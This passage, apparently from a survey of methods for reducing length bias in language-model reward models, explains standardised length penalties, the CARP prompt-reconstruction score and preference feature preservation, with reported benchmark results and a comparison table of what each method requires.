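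Standardising length is easier to carry over, because the average and standard deviation come from the model's own answers and need no labels. A Bradley–Terry model could include the term b(x)(L₁ − L₂)/SD(x), where b(x) is the effect of one standard deviation of length on prompt x. Standardising only sets the unit, so the developer would still have to learn from preferences whether b(x) is positive or negative. Always penalising length is also riskier in open-ended writing, where a short answer may leave out something useful and no automatic check would detect the omission.

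### Tying the reward to the prompt's intent

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, CARP, which scores an answer by how well the question can be guessed from it. If a reader could guess the question, the answer probably addressed it. CARP uses this score in training and doesn't measure length at all.

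They gathered about 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from large language models. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a text by a small set of active features, converted each answer into a list of numbers u. They then trained a decoder to predict the prompt's embedding e(x) from u. The decoder is linear, with weights W and a constant b, and its squared error is the alignment score:

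s(x, y) = ‖Wu + b − e(x)‖².

A lower score means that the answer reveals more about the prompt.

The score enters the reward model's loss, which becomes

−log σ[r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) + k(s(x, winner) − s(x, loser))].

The ideal solution is the ordinary reward minus k·s. Suppose an ordinary reward model would give the winner a 60% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41, and k times the gap between the two responses' s scores is 0.6. If the winner reveals more about the prompt than the loser does, the difference grows to 1.01, which corresponds to a 73% chance. If it reveals less, the difference falls to −0.19, so the loser gets the higher reward.

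#### How well CARP worked

To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 300 preferred answers to be longer or more sycophantic. The original had the lower score in 87.7% of cases when the decoder was trained on several answers per prompt, and in 79.3% when it was trained on one. Training on 80,000 prompts with one answer each raised the latter figure only to 83.3%. Several answers to one prompt help because what they share is more likely to come from the prompt.

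But the decoder's score did not distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. The preferred answer had the lower score in 48.7% of cases, which is close to chance. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score adds information human labels don't contain, but it also means the score cannot replace those labels.

Accuracy on RewardBench, weighted by number of comparisons, rose from 83.22% to 86.83% with Gemma 2 9B as the base model. The table compares this with Lu and colleagues' adaptation of the method that swaps answers between prompts.

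| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | Swapped answers | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Hard chat | 63.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 89.7% | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 82.9% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Weighted average | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |

*Results with Gemma 2 9B, from Lu and colleagues.*

On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, CARP reached 74.5%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary reward model and 75.5% for swapped answers, so its advantage over swapping depends on the model. When the 9B reward models chose the best of eight answers to AlpacaEval prompts, CARP raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.3% to 49.9% and shortened the average answer from 1,667 characters to 1,611. The uncorrected win rate did not change.

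CARP reduced safety accuracy on both models, from 83.2% to 79.1% on the smaller one. When a user asks how to make a weapon, the request may be harder to infer from a refusal than from dangerous instructions. Lu and colleagues anticipated this and switched the score off for the roughly 7% of training pairs whose preferred answer looked most off-topic. They also warn that the score may favour answers that are on topic but false.

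#### When the prompt determines the style

CARP's theory assumes that an answer combines the user's intent with artifacts, such as wordiness, that don't depend on the prompt. Answers to the same prompt then share the intent, while their artifacts vary and average out.

This assumption fails when someone asks for three uses of vinegar in under 20 words, because the prompt determines the appropriate length. The decoder might still learn that short answers tend to come from prompts with word limits, but only if its training data contained enough such prompts. A 15-word answer and a 150-word answer both show that the question was about vinegar. The longer one may make the prompt easier to reconstruct, particularly if it begins by repeating the question.

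The assumption can also fail when the prompt states no limit. If all four answers to a travel question have headings and run to 600 words, that style is part of what the answers share, and the decoder can't distinguish a style the user wanted from a habit the models have in common.

The length results suggest that CARP moves the reward towards global invariance. Lu and colleagues made longer and shorter versions of the same answers to general requests for help. With CARP, the share of pairs in which the reward model scored one version higher than the other went from 24.6% to 48.0%, close to the 50% expected of a reward that ignores length. In a similar test, its accuracy at scoring an on-topic answer above one that drifted off topic rose from 50.0% to 64.2%, so the reward also became more sensitive to the prompt's subject. Neither test included prompts that called for a particular length,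 so they don't show whether the model would score the short version higher when the user wanted a short answer.

### Predicting the preferred style

A person reading a prompt can often guess what kind of answer the user wants. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, trained classifiers to make such guesses. They were concerned about repeated training, in which a language model answers new prompts, receives labels for its answers and trains on them, because a slight preference for one style can grow with every round.

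They described preferences along five dimensions, each with five options. For style, the options are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings, and infers which option on each dimension probably led to each choice.
2. Five classifiers learn to predict these options from the prompt alone.
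3. An adjustment changes the predictions for new prompts so that each option is as common overall as in those comparisons.
4. GPT-4o turns the chosen options into a written instruction, which the language model receives along with the prompt.

The adjustment is easiest to see with only two options. Suppose conciseness mattered in 20% of the original comparisons, and the classifier gives it probabilities of 2%, 4%, 10% and 24% on four new prompts, an average of 10%. Multiplying the odds by about 2.5 on every prompt raises the probabilities to 5%, 9%, 22% and 44%, an average of 20%, and the fourth prompt is still the most likely to call for a concise answer.

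The last step resembles LIFT, since it turns an implied wish into an explicit instruction. The reward also depends on that instruction, because the language model labels its own new answers with the DPO reward formula, and the instruction is part of its input. But "be concise" is less precise than a word limit, since a concise explanation of a court ruling may need 200 words and a concise definition only ten.

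#### Does predicting the style help?

After four rounds of training, Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared versions of the method on AlpacaEval:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| No style instructions | 14.2% | 2,412 characters |
| Random style instructions | 11.6% | 1,211 characters |
| Instructions predicted from the prompt | 12.5% | 1,226 characters |
| Predicted instructions, adjusted to match the original data | 15.2% | 1,187 characters |

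The full method had the highest win rate, and its answers were half as long as those from training without style instructions. It also did better than a standard alternative, training with a separate reward model and a length penalty, which won 12.2% of the time with answers of 1,689 characters.

However, random instructions shortened responses almost as much, so matching the style to the prompt can't explain most of the reduction. Predicting the style raised the win rate by 0.9 percentage points compared with random instructions, and the adjustment added another 2.7 points. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, which is scored from 0 to 10, prediction alone lowered the score from 6.76 to 6.45, while the full method reached 6.88. Kim, Yoon and colleagues say the classifiers can be inaccurate because some options are rare in the data. The adjustment may help by making those options more common,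 but it adds no new information about any individual prompt.

Matching the original data also preserves any biases in it. If GPT-4 rated longer answers higher because they looked thorough, GPT-4o may record informativeness as the reason, and training will keep that preference at its original level. The adjustment assumes that new prompts resemble the old ones. If the original comparisons covered many kinds of request and the new prompts are all summaries, forcing conciseness down to 20% would be a mistake. In these experiments, both sets of prompts came from the same dataset.

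#### Correcting the reward directly

A developer could skip the written instruction and use a predicted length in the reward itself. This adaptive length correction would replace L*(x) in the formula at the start of this section with a length predicted from the prompt. It could penalise a 400-word answer to one question and a 50-word answer to another.

A reward model can learn the appropriate length from preferences only if the comparisons include answers both shorter and longer than that length. If the best length is 100 words and every pair contains answers of 200 and 400 words, raters will favour the shorter answer every time, but they would do the same if the best length were 50 words or even 250. Differences in content would make the estimate even less certain, so a developer would need answers that vary in length but say much the same thing.

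### What each method requires

The methods differ in the information they need about a prompt and in whether that information can turn a preference for short answers into a preference for long ones.

| Method | Information about the prompt | Can the preferred direction change? | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | A stated word limit | Yes, when an answer breaks the limit | General requests, pooled |
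| Standardised length penalty | Lengths of correct answers to it | No, shorter is always better | Mathematics |
| CARE | Whether its shorter or longer answers are more often correct | Yes | Mathematics |
| CARP | An embedding of its text | Not by design, since length counts as an artifact | Four RewardBench categories |
| Preference feature preservation | A predicted style | Yes, through the written instruction | General requests, pooled |

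Only two of the studies of general requests break down their main results by type of task, and neither breakdown shows whether the model chose suitable lengths. CARP's results for each category show how often a reward model picks the better answer. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* splits its LIFT results on the standard MT-Bench, which has no added length limits, into two groups of tasks. Compared with DPO, LIFT lowered Llama 2 70B's score on mathematics, coding and reasoning from 5.30 to 4.77 and raised its score on the remaining tasks from 8.74 to 9.21. The average answer across both groups grew from 189 words to 275, so the extra words could have gone to the tasks that needed them or been spread over all the tasks.
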